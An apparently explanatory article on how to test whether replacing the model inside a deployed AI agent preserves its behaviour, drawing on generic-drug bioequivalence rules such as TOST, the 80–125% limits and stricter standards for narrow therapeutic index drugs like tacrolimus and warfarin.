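# Behavioural equivalence standards for replacing the model inside a deployed AI agent

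## What changes when the model inside an agent is replaced

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps, such as looking up an order, editing a file or making a payment. New models appear every few months and providers withdraw old ones, so a company that runs an agent will eventually have to replace the model inside it, usually while the agent is in daily use. A behavioural equivalence standard sets how much the agent's behaviour may differ after the replacement and what evidence the company needs before going ahead.

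### The parts of an agent

An agent that handles refund requests for an online shop, for example, is built around a language model, which receives text and produces text, including requests to use a tool. The harness is the code that gives the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and limits what it can do. The tools might be an order database and a payment system. Permissions set what the agent may do with the tools, such as pay refunds up to $200 without a human's approval. Stored state is whatever lasts from one conversation to the next, such as notes on a customer, unfinished tasks and summaries the model wrote last month.

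An episode is one complete run of the agent on one task. For example, a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The harness combines the shop's refund policy, the message and any stored notes into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, such as an order look-up. The harness checks the call against the permissions, runs it, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the agent pays the refund, refuses it or hands the case to a person.

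A model swap replaces the model and keeps the rest of the agent. The model in use is the incumbent, and the proposed replacement is the candidate. The model picks every action, and its output at one step becomes its input at the next. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of going right, 82% of episodes go right from start to finish. At 98% per step, 67% do. Real steps are not independent, and agents recover from some mistakes, but small differences per step can still add up over an episode, which is a reason to compare whole episodes rather than single replies.

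The parts that stay also affect how the new model behaves, because engineers fitted them to the incumbent. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, says that engineers tailor their software to one model, then change the model, and "a new model just maybe acts differently". He expects the harness to affect results more than the choice among the current leading models, and Box now tests harnesses and models together. If he is right, a candidate's score on a public benchmark, obtained in somebody else's harness, is weak evidence of how it will behave in the shop's refund agent.

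Sometimes the rest of the agent can't be kept exactly as it was. Many harnesses used to send a "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's output is. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's newer models return an error when a request sets temperature to anything but the default, and the latest version of its programming interface has dropped the setting. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a company's own examples, does not carry over to a replacement model. Marshall reports that PayPal decided to do less fine-tuning partly for that reason. Any repair made to accommodate the new model, such as removing the temperature setting, is a second change to the agent, so a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of both changes.

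### How a swap comes about

In the simplest case, a company replaces the model because a better one has come out. It may also want a cheaper or faster model, which often means a smaller one. Or it may keep the same model in a compressed build, which stores the model's numerical weights less precisely so that it runs on less hardware. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) add less obvious reasons in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, a paper about customer-service software at the company Verint. These include expansion into a region where the old model is unavailable and poor results in a new language. They considered models from several vendors, and switching vendors is a larger change than moving to the next version from the same one.

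Sometimes a provider replaces the model inside an agent without anyone at the company that runs the agent deciding on it. This can happen when the company uses an alias, a model name that points to whichever version is newest. Google moves its "latest" aliases to the new model at every release, with two weeks' notice by email. It advises most production applications to name a specific stable model instead, and gives gemini-3.5-flash as an example. Since 8 October 2026, however, Google has automatically sent requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash, so even companies that had followed the advice and fixed their version to that model got a new one. On the same day, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

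The new model may not be closely related to the old one. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, records that Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026. Google announced this on 2 November and warned of incompatible changes in how the new model handles tool calls, the part of the interface that an agent depends on most. From 15 December, it will also send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. The request format and the price per token (the unit of text providers bill by) will stay the same, but Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks, so bills and response times may rise.

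Companies can also let a router, which is software that selects a model for each request, make the choice. The model may then change from one request to the next. Varun Talwar, co-founder of Tetrate, which sells such a router, said at an event that Marshall covered that some customers no longer care which model they get. He also said that Tetrate is not yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task, and that customers try the automatic setting with one team first.

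### How much notice providers give

The most common forced swap follows a retirement. The provider announces a date, and after it requests to the old model fail. OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum notice periods for their own models, as does AWS's *Model lifecycle* for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon hosts models from many makers. These were the terms in November and early December 2026:

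| Provider | Models | Minimum notice | A recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice 23 November 2026, retirement 22 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | Generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: notice 11 June 2026, shutdown 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants, image models | 3 months | GPT-image-2: notice 10 November 2026, shutdown 10 February 2027 |
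| OpenAI | Previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5-cyber-preview: notice 5 November 2026, shutdown 1 February 2027 |
| AWS | On Bedrock since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most, 45 days for the others | GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception and follows OpenAI's terms |
| Google | Previews | 2 weeks | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: changelog notice 26 February 2026, shutdown 9 March 2026 |

The minimums are less firm than they look. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Google sets no fixed period for stable models on its cloud platform, and in *model versions* it promises only that a retirement date will follow once the next stable version is out. A model's dates on Bedrock may also differ from its maker's, and in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* AWS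 guarantees at least 12 months of availability for models launched there before September 2026. Casey and colleagues put the whole cycle of retirement and migration at roughly 12 months.

A company that wants to compare the old model with its replacement also has to run both before the old one is retired. On Bedrock, an existing customer may lose access earlier, after 15 days without using a model that is scheduled for retirement. Some providers allow exceptions. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, and AWS mentions private arrangements.

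### What companies report

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked about model swaps in an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production AI system within the past year and kept the application around it. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% described it as close to a configuration change. The new model did as well as the old one or better, according to 55%. The other 45% said either that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model.

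The survey covered production AI systems in general, so the share for agents could be higher or lower. It included no questions about why companies swapped models or which parts they reworked. Still, the numbers are concerning given the notice periods, because a swap that takes more than a month uses up at least half of a 60-day notice, and a company cannot return to the original model once the provider has switched it off.

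The 55% figure is also open to some doubt, because "as well as the old one" is the respondent's own judgement. A company can reach it after a careful comparison or after a few days without complaints. Providers give little guidance on how to make the comparison. OpenAI tells customers to run representative requests on both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch, and Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the retirement date. Neither company specifies how many test cases to run or how large a difference should stop the switch.

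### Three questions a test can ask

Suppose the shop runs both models on the same 100 past refund requests, and staff judge each decision right or wrong. The numbers are invented:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 82 | 8 |
| Incumbent wrong | 4 | 6 |

The incumbent model gets 90 right and the candidate 86. The usual test of whether this difference is significant looks only at the 12 cases where the models disagree, which split 8 to 4 in the incumbent's favour. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 39% of the time. That is far above the customary 5% threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant, and many reports would stop there and recommend the swap.

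That would be a mistake, because a hundred cases are too few to tell whether the candidate is slightly better than the incumbent or makes nearly ten more wrong decisions in every hundred. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about −9.7 to +1.7 percentage points. An interval computed this way captures the true value in 90% of repeated samples. Even if each model had scored 90, with six disagreements in each direction, the interval would still extend 5.7 points on either side of zero.

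The other two questions need a margin, the largest difference that the company accepts as harmless. If the margin is 3 points, the shop accepts up to 300 more wrong decisions on 10,000 requests a month. It should decide whether that is acceptable before it sees any results, since a margin chosen afterwards can make almost any result pass. A non-inferiority test checks whether the candidate is worse by more than the margin, and passes only if the whole interval lies above −3. An equivalence test checks whether the two models differ by more than the margin in either direction, and passes only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. The shop's candidate fails both tests. These results are inconclusive and don't show that it is worse, so the shop needs to test more cases. If the models disagree on 12% of requests, even models with equal scores need about 360 cases to pass the equivalence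 test.

Conversely, with enough data, a difference can be statistically significant even when the candidate is equivalent within the margin. If a candidate scores one point lower on 10,000 cases with the same rate of disagreement, the interval for the difference is about −1.6 to −0.4 points, which excludes zero but stays within the margin.

Real comparisons can be inconclusive in the same way as the invented case. Casey and colleagues compared a model called Nova Lite with their incumbent on an internal test set and estimated that it was 0.74 points better, with a 90% interval from −4.75 to 6.36. A 3-point margin would have left that result open too. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a paper on measuring how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, argues that "no effect observed" does not show that two conditions agree, and that a claim of equivalence needs a margin fixed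 in advance and an equivalence test such as TOST. On one of the paper's benchmarks, three comparisons on 198 questions each were inconclusive at the chosen margin. In one of the three, the interval excluded zero, which indicated the direction of the difference but not whether it was small enough to ignore.

The paper also calls for paired data, meaning that both conditions are tested on the same cases, as the shop's two models were. If the shop had given each model a different set of 100 requests and seen the same scores, the interval would have widened to about −11.5 to +3.5, because one set might have been harder than the other. Pairing also shows which cases only one model got right. The eight that the incumbent got right and the candidate got wrong, known as negative flips, may matter more to customers than the net loss of four. Pairing takes some care with an agent, because both models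 have to start each episode from the same request, account records and stored notes, and a refund that the first model paid must not be visible to the second. Models also vary from run to run, so some of the 12 disagreements might have appeared between two runs of the incumbent alone.

Non-inferiority is the sensible test for the share of decisions an agent gets right, because an upgrade is meant to raise it. But many other changes in an agent's behaviour can do harm in either direction. If the share of requests that the refund agent pays goes up by ten points, the shop loses money, and if it goes down by ten, some customers probably lose refunds they were owed. The agent can also hand cases to a person too often or too rarely. For behaviour of this kind, a company needs an equivalence test, with limits on both sides.

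### Why compare this with drugs

Drug regulators have long experience with a similar substitution. The maker of a generic drug normally shows that the body absorbs it and the original alike, within limits the regulator set beforehand, instead of repeating the original's clinical trials. A similar comparison for agents would need a measure (what to count, and over which episodes) and a margin for it. It would also need tighter margins for tight-limit behaviours, those in which a small change can cause serious or irreversible harm, and surveillance after the swap for harms too rare or too slow to show up in testing. No known standard in force applies this scheme to AI agents, so each transfer of a drug rule to a model swap is a proposal. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, which is a good reason to expect the same effects from the same blood levels. A candidate model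 usually shares no such ingredient with the incumbent, so a match on the tasks a company tested is weaker evidence about the tasks it did not test.

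## Generic drugs: the 80–125% limits

The Hatch-Waxman Amendments, a 1984 US law, allow the maker of a generic drug to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its copy is equivalent to the original instead of running new clinical trials. The copy must contain the same amount of the same active ingredient and be bioequivalent, which means that the ingredient reaches the bloodstream at about the same rate and to about the same extent. Davit, Nwakama and colleagues (2009) report in *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* that generics made up 69% of US prescriptions in 2008 but only 16% of prescription spending.

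Having the same dose of the same ingredient does not guarantee that two drugs are equivalent. In the early 1970s, doctors reported poisonings with the heart drug digoxin. The review article *Bioequivalence* recounts that a British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased how much digoxin the body absorbed from one brand of tablet. Cases like this led regulators to ask for absorption measurements.

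### Why blood levels can replace clinical trials

A tablet has to dissolve, and the body has to absorb its active ingredient, before the drug can act throughout the body. Two makers' tablets can differ in their fillers, coating or particle size, which all affect how fast and how completely this happens. Once in the blood, however, the active ingredient is the same molecule whoever made the tablet. According to Davit and colleagues, the FDA's approach assumes that if an ingredient is safe and effective after absorption, any product that delivers it to the blood at the same rate and to the same extent will have the same effect.

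Some direct evidence supports the assumption. Davit and colleagues cite a study of 49,673 people taking brand-name or generic metoprolol, a blood-pressure drug, which found no difference in serious cardiovascular events after adjusting for other differences between the groups. They also cite a review of 47 studies of cardiovascular drugs, which found equivalent clinical results for all the beta-blockers and statins it covered, but for only 71% of the calcium channel blockers.

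### The crossover study

Researchers usually compare the two products in a crossover study. Half of the volunteers take a single dose of the generic first and the other half take the original first. After a break long enough for the drug to leave the body, each volunteer takes the other product. The volunteers are normally healthy adults who have fasted overnight, because illness and food would add variation unrelated to the products.

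After each dose, researchers take 12 to 18 blood samples and plot the drug's concentration over time. The area under this curve, or AUC, measures total exposure to the drug. The FDA uses the curve's highest point, Cmax, as an indirect measure of how fast the body absorbs the drug. Two products can have the same AUC but different peaks, for example when one dissolves more slowly.

A short formula shows why it helps to give both products to the same person:

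AUC = (F × D) / (V × k)

F is the fraction of the dose that the body absorbs, D is the dose, V reflects how widely the drug spreads through the body, and k is the rate at which the body removes it. V and k depend on the person, and D is the same both times. If V and k stay constant between the two doses, dividing one AUC by the other cancels D, V and k and leaves the ratio of the two absorbed fractions, which depends on the tablet.

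### The rule

The FDA accepts a generic as bioequivalent if, for both AUC and Cmax, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's geometric mean to the original's lies entirely within 80–125%. Statisticians call this average bioequivalence because it compares averages over all the volunteers rather than the difference within each one.

A geometric mean is the average of the values' logarithms, converted back to the original scale. Suppose a generic doubles one volunteer's exposure and halves another's. The ordinary average of the ratios 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the generic delivers more drug overall. The geometric mean is 1, meaning no overall difference. Taking logarithms also turns the multiplications and divisions in the AUC formula into additions and subtractions, which the standard statistical model can handle. It also reduces the skew in blood data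 caused by a few people with very high levels.

The limits are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, because the natural logarithms of 0.80 and 1.25 are −0.223 and +0.223. The generic's level may be at most 20% below the original's, and the original's may be at most 20% below the generic's. The second condition limits the ratio of generic to original to 1/0.80, or 1.25. The limits were commonly 80% and 120% when Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out the statistical method that the FDA now uses. Under those limits, the verdict could depend on which product counted as the original. For example, a ratio of 0.82 passes, but its inverse, 1.22, fails.

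Schuirmann's method is TOST, the two one-sided tests. The first test tries to rule out that the generic's level is too low, and the second tries to rule out that it is too high:

t₁ = (d − ln 0.80) / SE  and  t₂ = (ln 1.25 − d) / SE

Here d is the logarithm of the observed ratio, and SE is its standard error, which measures how far d is likely to be off by chance. The generic passes only if both t₁ and t₂ reach the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The result is always the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the limits, because a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end. The chance of approving a product whose true ratio is exactly at a limit is at most 5%. Using two tests does not raise this to 10%, because the true ratio cannot be both too low and too high.

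### Two worked examples

In an example crossover study, 24 volunteers take a drug whose level in the same person varies by about 20% from one dose to the next, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.198 on the log scale. The standard error is 0.198 × √(2/24), or 0.057, and each test has a threshold of 1.72. The interval therefore extends 1.72 × 0.057, or about 0.098, on either side of d, roughly 10% in each direction. The table gives the results for two invented generics in a study of this size, and also for the second generic in a study twice as large.

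| Observed ratio | Volunteers | t₁ (not too low) | t₂ (not too high) | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 24 | 3.01 | 4.80 | 0.861–1.048 | Passes |
| 0.88 | 24 | 1.67 | 6.14 | 0.798–0.971 | Fails |
| 0.88 | 48 | 2.36 | 8.68 | 0.822–0.942 | Passes |

The second generic narrowly fails because its lower limit is 79.77%. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), which covers applications for generics, sets the minimum at 80.00% after rounding to two decimals. The generic delivers an estimated 12% too little, and its failure doesn't show that the shortfall is as large as 20%. The same ratio would have passed with 48 volunteers.

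The maker cannot add 24 volunteers after seeing the first result. ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), the current international guideline, allows a maker to add volunteers only if the study plan provides for this and nobody yet knows any of the blood results. The maker may run a new study, but the FDA requires it to submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including the failed ones, and to explain each failure.

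With 24 volunteers and 20% variation, the observed ratio has to lie between about 0.88 and 1.13 for the generic to pass. At 30% variation, the range narrows to 0.93 to 1.08. Above about 47%, even a ratio of exactly 1 fails. A maker whose study has more variation therefore needs a closer match or more volunteers.

### Earlier rules that rewarded weak studies

Before adopting this rule, in the early years of its generics programme, the FDA used the ordinary test for a significant difference and accepted a generic if the test found none. Davit and colleagues describe how a nearly identical product could fail because a careful study picked up a trivial difference, while a very different product could pass if the data were noisy enough. The refund shop would have made the same mistake if it had approved its candidate because a test found no significant difference.

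The FDA then also required the study to have an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin, a rule that became known as the power approach. This excluded the weakest studies, but Schuirmann showed that a more precise study could still fail where a less precise one passed. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. Under the power approach, the products count as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, even though the second estimate is three times as precise. Under TOST, they count as equivalent only if the standard error is 2.

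Many users of the power approach also underestimated its risk. They believed that the chance of wrongly accepting a product was 5%, because they ran the significance test at that level, but Schuirmann calculated that it could reach 6% in a study of 12 volunteers and nearly 10% in one of about 40. The statisticians Hauck and Anderson had proposed a replacement that passed more products than TOST, but it could also pass a study that had established nothing. If the evidence against "too low" had a p-value of 0.44 and the evidence against "too high" had one of 0.40, their method subtracted the second from the first, giving 0.04, a significant result. Schuirmann objected that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study" and that such a study should have no chance of showing equivalence.

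In its 1992 guidance, the FDA recommended TOST with the 80–125% limits. The US statute still uses the older criterion and defines a generic as bioequivalent if its rate and extent of absorption "do not show a significant difference" from those of the original.

According to Davit and colleagues, the 20% margin came from FDA medical experts, who decided that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration would not matter clinically. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) likewise attributes the limits to "a clinical judgment". Schuirmann wrote that the margin is chosen by specialists in medicine and drug formulation, "not by the statistician!", and his statistical procedure takes it as given.

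### How much generics differ in practice

In practice, generics differ from the original drug by much less than the limits might suggest, because the whole interval has to fit within them. People often misread the limits as allowing a generic to deliver 20% less or 25% more of the drug. Davit and colleagues reviewed 2,070 studies of generic tablets and capsules that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007. The generic differed from the original by an average of 3.56% in AUC and 4.35% in Cmax. In nearly 98% of the studies, the difference in AUC was below 10%.

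The true differences may be even smaller, because in a study like the worked examples, a generic identical to the original would show an average difference of about 4.5% by chance. Only 49 of the 2,070 studies found a difference in AUC above 10%. Most of the 39 drugs in those 49 studies have levels that vary a lot within the same person, and none is a narrow therapeutic index drug.

The review is good evidence about the generics on the market, but not about how often a maker's attempt fails, because it covered only studies that had passed. Until 2009, makers did not have to submit failed studies. The limits also allow a larger difference. In a study with about 60 volunteers and 20% variation, a generic with an observed ratio of 0.85 would pass. Makers have little reason to aim for this, since a product that far from the original needs a larger study and is more likely to fail it.

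### The rule today

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry associations, adopted its M13A guideline on 23 July 2024. It covers tablets, capsules and similar products that release their active ingredient immediately. It sets limits of 80.00–125.00% for the 90% confidence interval and requires at least 12 volunteers in a crossover study. When a drug needs to act quickly, as a painkiller may, the maker must also compare a measure of early exposure.

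M13A took effect in the European Union on 25 January 2025 (European Medicines Agency, *ICH Guideline M13A on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms*). In the United States, the FDA began to apply it in October 2024 and has since made more than 800 revisions to its guidance on individual products. On 28 May 2026, the FDA published two final guidances on bioequivalence. One aligns its general recommendations for generics with M13A, and the other replaces the 2001 statistical guidance (FDA, 2026).

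The second part of the ICH series, *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), adopted on 4 August, covers when a maker can skip human studies for additional strengths of the same product. The third and final part will cover drugs with highly variable levels and narrow therapeutic index drugs, which need tighter limits. The FDA expects a draft in June 2027.

### What carries over to a model swap

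Much of the procedure can carry over to replacing a model. Paired testing of two models corresponds to a crossover study, and TOST works the same way once the company has set a margin. The company can also adapt the FDA's rule on failed studies by keeping a record of every test run. Otherwise a team could retest a borderline candidate until it passes, which is easy because each run costs little and gives slightly different results.

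The 80–125% limits do not carry over to agents, because the 20% figure reflects a judgement about blood levels. If the shop's refund agent pays 60% of requests, those limits would allow the new model to pay between 48% and 75%. On 10,000 requests a month, the upper limit would allow 1,500 extra refunds. The people who understand what those refunds cost the shop should set the margin, just as medical experts set it for drugs.

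The more serious problem is that two different models have no common ingredient. ICH defines bioequivalence only for two products "containing the same drug(s)", so two different models could not qualify even in principle. Tool calls and messages could still serve as something like an agent's bloodstream, because everything it does to the outside world passes through them. If two models make the same calls with the same details, the shop's accounts end up the same. This is a good reason to compare tool calls, and for the tested requests that comparison is enough.

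But the drug rule also depends on extrapolating from a few dozen healthy volunteers to a large population of patients. This works because the same molecule acts on the patients whichever tablet they take. Two models, however, can make identical calls on 1,000 test requests and still reach them in different ways. Nothing known about language models guarantees that their calls will still match if the next customer writes in another language or attaches a forged receipt.

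Even for drugs, equivalence under one condition sometimes fails to hold under another. ICH therefore requires two studies for tablets and capsules with certain complex formulations, one on an empty stomach and one after a meal. Davit and colleagues describe a generic solution of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, that was equivalent to the original when volunteers took it in water but not in apple juice. Since even products with the same active ingredient can differ in this way, a company should expect two models that match on one type of request to differ on another.

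The strength of the objection depends on the swap. A compressed build of the incumbent comes closest to a generic, because its weights are rounded copies of the incumbent's. A new version from the same provider may share training data and methods with the old one, but the agent's operator usually can't find out how much. The operator has even less reason to assume that untested behaviour will match if the new model comes from another provider.

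When regulators can't judge a drug's effect from blood levels, as with some skin creams, and other methods are impossible or insufficient, the maker can compare how patients fare on the two products. US regulations rank these clinical comparisons below blood measurements for accuracy, sensitivity and reproducibility. A model swap is more like this case than like an ordinary generic. The company has to directly compare the outcomes it cares about, and it should expect to need more data.

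The shop also has to compare many more measurements than the two, AUC and Cmax, on which a typical generic passes. No single measurement of an agent is known to represent the others, so it is safest to list every behaviour in which a change could do harm and give each one its own margin. A candidate that matches the incumbent on the share of correct refund decisions may still skip the order look-up more often, or reveal one customer's address to another. The shop would need to test these behaviours separately and, if it serves customers in several languages, in each language.

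Testing more behaviours does not make it easier for a bad candidate to pass if it must pass every test. ICH applies this logic to studies of several new formulations. The maker needs no statistical correction if all of them must pass, but may need one if a single pass is enough. A company may likewise need a correction if it tests several candidates and adopts whichever passes. If five candidates have true differences exactly at the margin, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 23% if the results are independent.

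Requiring a candidate to pass many tests makes a good candidate more likely to fail. Suppose a candidate truly matches the incumbent on 20 behaviours and has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it passes all 20 only 12% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing them all, it needs about a 98.9% chance of passing each one. With the refund example's margin of 3 points and disagreement on 12% of cases, that raises the size of the test set from about 1,440 cases to about 2,330. The 360 cases calculated earlier are enough only if the two scores come out exactly level. One episode can provide data on many behaviours, just as one set of blood samples provides both AUC and Cmax, so 20 behaviours do not need 20 test sets. Behaviours that arise in only a few episodes still need cases of their own.

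Over time, a company might shorten the list of behaviours it tests. The FDA accepts some laboratory tests of how a tablet releases its ingredient instead of a study in humans, once researchers have shown that the laboratory result predicts the blood level. Similarly, if two behaviours of an agent have changed together through several swaps, the company could test one and only spot-check the other. It would need records from those swaps to justify this, and a relationship that held between versions of one vendor's model may not hold for a model from another vendor.

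## Drugs with a narrow safe range: tacrolimus and warfarin

The 80–125% limits rest on a judgement that a 20% difference in blood level does not matter clinically, but for some drugs it does. Transplant patients take tacrolimus to keep their immune system from attacking the new organ. If the blood level is too low, the body may reject the organ, and too high a level can damage the kidneys or cause tremors and seizures. Warfarin prevents blood clots, so too little can leave a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding.

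The FDA classes tacrolimus and warfarin as narrow therapeutic index drugs. It defines these as drugs for which small differences in dose or blood level may cause serious treatment failure, or side effects that threaten life or lead to lasting disability (Jiang, *Understanding Generic Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*).

### How the FDA classifies a drug

The FDA looks for five features in a drug with a narrow safe range. The drug's effective and toxic levels are close together, and a level outside the safe range has severe consequences. Doctors monitor patients with regular tests and adjust the dose in small steps. The drug's level in the same person varies little or moderately from one dose to the next, normally by no more than 30%. The FDA's *Draft Guidance on Warfarin Sodium* (2026) finds all five in warfarin, which doctors adjust by 10% to 25% at a time. To protect volunteers in warfarin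 studies, the guidance excludes older people and carriers of certain gene variants that increase sensitivity to the drug. The FDA (2026) gives the same five reasons for tacrolimus.

Jiang's slides show how the features combine for several drugs. For all four drugs below, a low level leads to treatment failure and doctors can adjust the dose in small steps.

| Drug | Toxic level ÷ effective level | Within-person variation (AUC) | Routine monitoring | Narrow index? |
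|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacrolimus | About 2 | 21.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Carbamazepine (epilepsy) | 2.5 | 12.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Phenytoin (epilepsy) | 2.7 | 10.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Lamotrigine (epilepsy) | 10 | 10% | No | No |

Lamotrigine is not in the class, even though too little of it can cause seizures, because its toxic level is about ten times its effective level. The FDA therefore considers both how bad the harm would be and how close normal use comes to it, without applying a strict cut-off. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, cite a US regulation that defines a narrow ratio as less than 2. The ratios for carbamazepine and phenytoin are both higher. They argue that no single feature determines whether a drug belongs in the class, and find that lists of these drugs differ from country to country.

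### The FDA's three tests

In an ordinary crossover study, each volunteer takes each product once. For narrow therapeutic index drugs, the FDA recommends four periods, so that each volunteer takes each product twice. Half take generic, brand, generic, brand, and the other half start with the brand. Giving the same person the brand twice shows how much its results vary from one dose to the next. An ordinary study can't separate this variation from the generic's.

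The generic has to pass three tests on both AUC and Cmax. The first scales the limits to the brand's own variation. Schuirmann (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products*, gives the criterion:

(μT − μR)² / σR² < θ, where θ = (ln(1/0.9) / 0.10)² ≈ 1.11

Here μT and μR are the averages of the generic's and the brand's measurements after taking logarithms, and σR is the brand's within-person standard deviation on the same scale. The FDA chose the constants 1/0.9 and 0.10. Taking the square root of both sides turns the criterion into a pair of limits:

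|μT − μR| < 1.054 × σR

If σR is 0.10, the limits are 90% and 111.11%. If the brand varies half as much, the generic's average may differ from the brand's by only half as much on the log scale.

Warfarin varied very little in the applications that the FDA reviewed between 1996 and 2008. Its average variation was 5.7% for AUC and 12.7% for Cmax, according to figures from an FDA presentation quoted in the forum thread *FDA scaling for NTIDs*. For AUC, σR is therefore about 0.057. Multiplying this by 1.054 gives 0.060, so the limits are 94.2% and 106.2%. For Cmax, the limits are 87.5% and 114.3%.

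Suppose a study of 24 volunteers estimates that a generic delivers 5% more warfarin than the brand and varies as much. The 90% interval for the AUC ratio is 102.9% to 107.1%. This is well within the ordinary limits, but its upper end is above 106.2%, so the generic fails. A generic with an estimated ratio of 103% has an interval of 101.0% to 105.1% and passes. The formal test is slightly stricter than this comparison, because σR is also an estimate. Statisticians calculate a 95% upper confidence bound for (μT − μR)² − θσR², and the generic passes if the bound is below zero. The bound is about +0.0014 for the first generic and −0.0007 for the second.

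The generic must also pass the ordinary test with the 80–125% limits. Without this requirement, a generic's limits would be wider than those for an ordinary drug if the brand varied by more than about 21.4%.

The third test compares how consistent the two drugs are within the same person. A generic that gives a patient 75% of the brand's level one day and 133% the next matches the brand on average, but the patient alternates between too little and too much. The FDA therefore calculates a 90% confidence interval for σT/σR, the generic's within-person standard deviation divided by the brand's, and requires the interval's upper end to be at most 2.5.

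Small studies measure variation poorly, so the limit of 2.5 is less generous than it looks. With 24 volunteers, the observed ratio has to be below about 1.75 to pass. If the limit were 1.5, about four in ten generics that vary exactly as much as the brand would fail by chance.

The FDA also sets tighter manufacturing limits for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index. According to Jiang, a tablet of such a drug must contain 95–105% of the labelled amount, compared with 90–110% for other drugs.

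### Fixed limits in Europe and wider limits for variable drugs

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses fixed limits. The interval for AUC must lie within 90.00–111.11%, and the same limits apply to Cmax only if the peak is particularly important for safety, effectiveness or monitoring. Fixed limits are simpler than scaled ones and don't loosen when the brand varies more. But Paixao, Garcia Arieta and colleagues (2024), some of whom work at the EMA, point out in *A Two-Way Proposal for the Determination of Bioequivalence for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* that the EMA's limits require larger trials, especially for drugs with medium or high variation. At 20% variation, a maker whose product is identical to the brand needs 16 volunteers for an 80% chance of passing the ordinary limits and just over 60 for the EMA's. The paper proposes scaled limits for Europe as well.

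The FDA also scales the limits for highly variable drugs, but it makes them wider. These are drugs whose level varies by 30% or more within a person and which do not have a narrow therapeutic index. Schuirmann attributes the reasoning to Leslie Benet, a professor of pharmacology, who argued that the drug must be safe over a wide range because patients in the brand's clinical trials did well even though their blood levels varied widely between doses. The formula is the same except that its constants are 1.25 and 0.25, and the estimated ratio must still lie between 80% and 125%.

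| Brand's within-person variation | Narrow index, FDA | Narrow index, EMA (AUC) | Other drugs, FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.87–105.41% | 90.00–111.11% | 80.00–125.00% |
| 10% | 90.02–111.08% | 90.00–111.11% | 80.00–125.00% |
| 20% | 81.17–123.20% | 90.00–111.11% | 80.00–125.00% |
| 40% | 80.00–125.00% | 90.00–111.11% | 70.9–141.0% |

Good trial results despite high variation are evidence that a drug has a wide safe range, but low variation is not evidence of a narrow one, as lamotrigine shows. The two groups are therefore not quite the mirror images that the review *Bioequivalence* calls them, and the FDA has to decide first, from the evidence on harm, whether a drug belongs in the narrow class.

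Other regulators use different rules, so for now the same generic can pass in one country and fail in another. Liu and colleagues report that Canada allows 90–112% for AUC, Japan usually keeps the ordinary limits, and China uses three tests like the FDA's. Zhang, Tampal and Raines (2025) report in *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline* that an ICH working group began drafting a common guideline for these drugs, M13C, in February 2025.

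### Accord's tacrolimus

In August 2011, the FDA approved Accord Healthcare's generic tacrolimus capsules. An early version of the FDA's *Draft Guidance on Tacrolimus* had asked makers for an ordinary two-period crossover study. The FDA classed tacrolimus as a narrow therapeutic index drug in 2011 and recommended the stricter study design in 2012. Transplant specialists began to worry about the generics it had approved before then.

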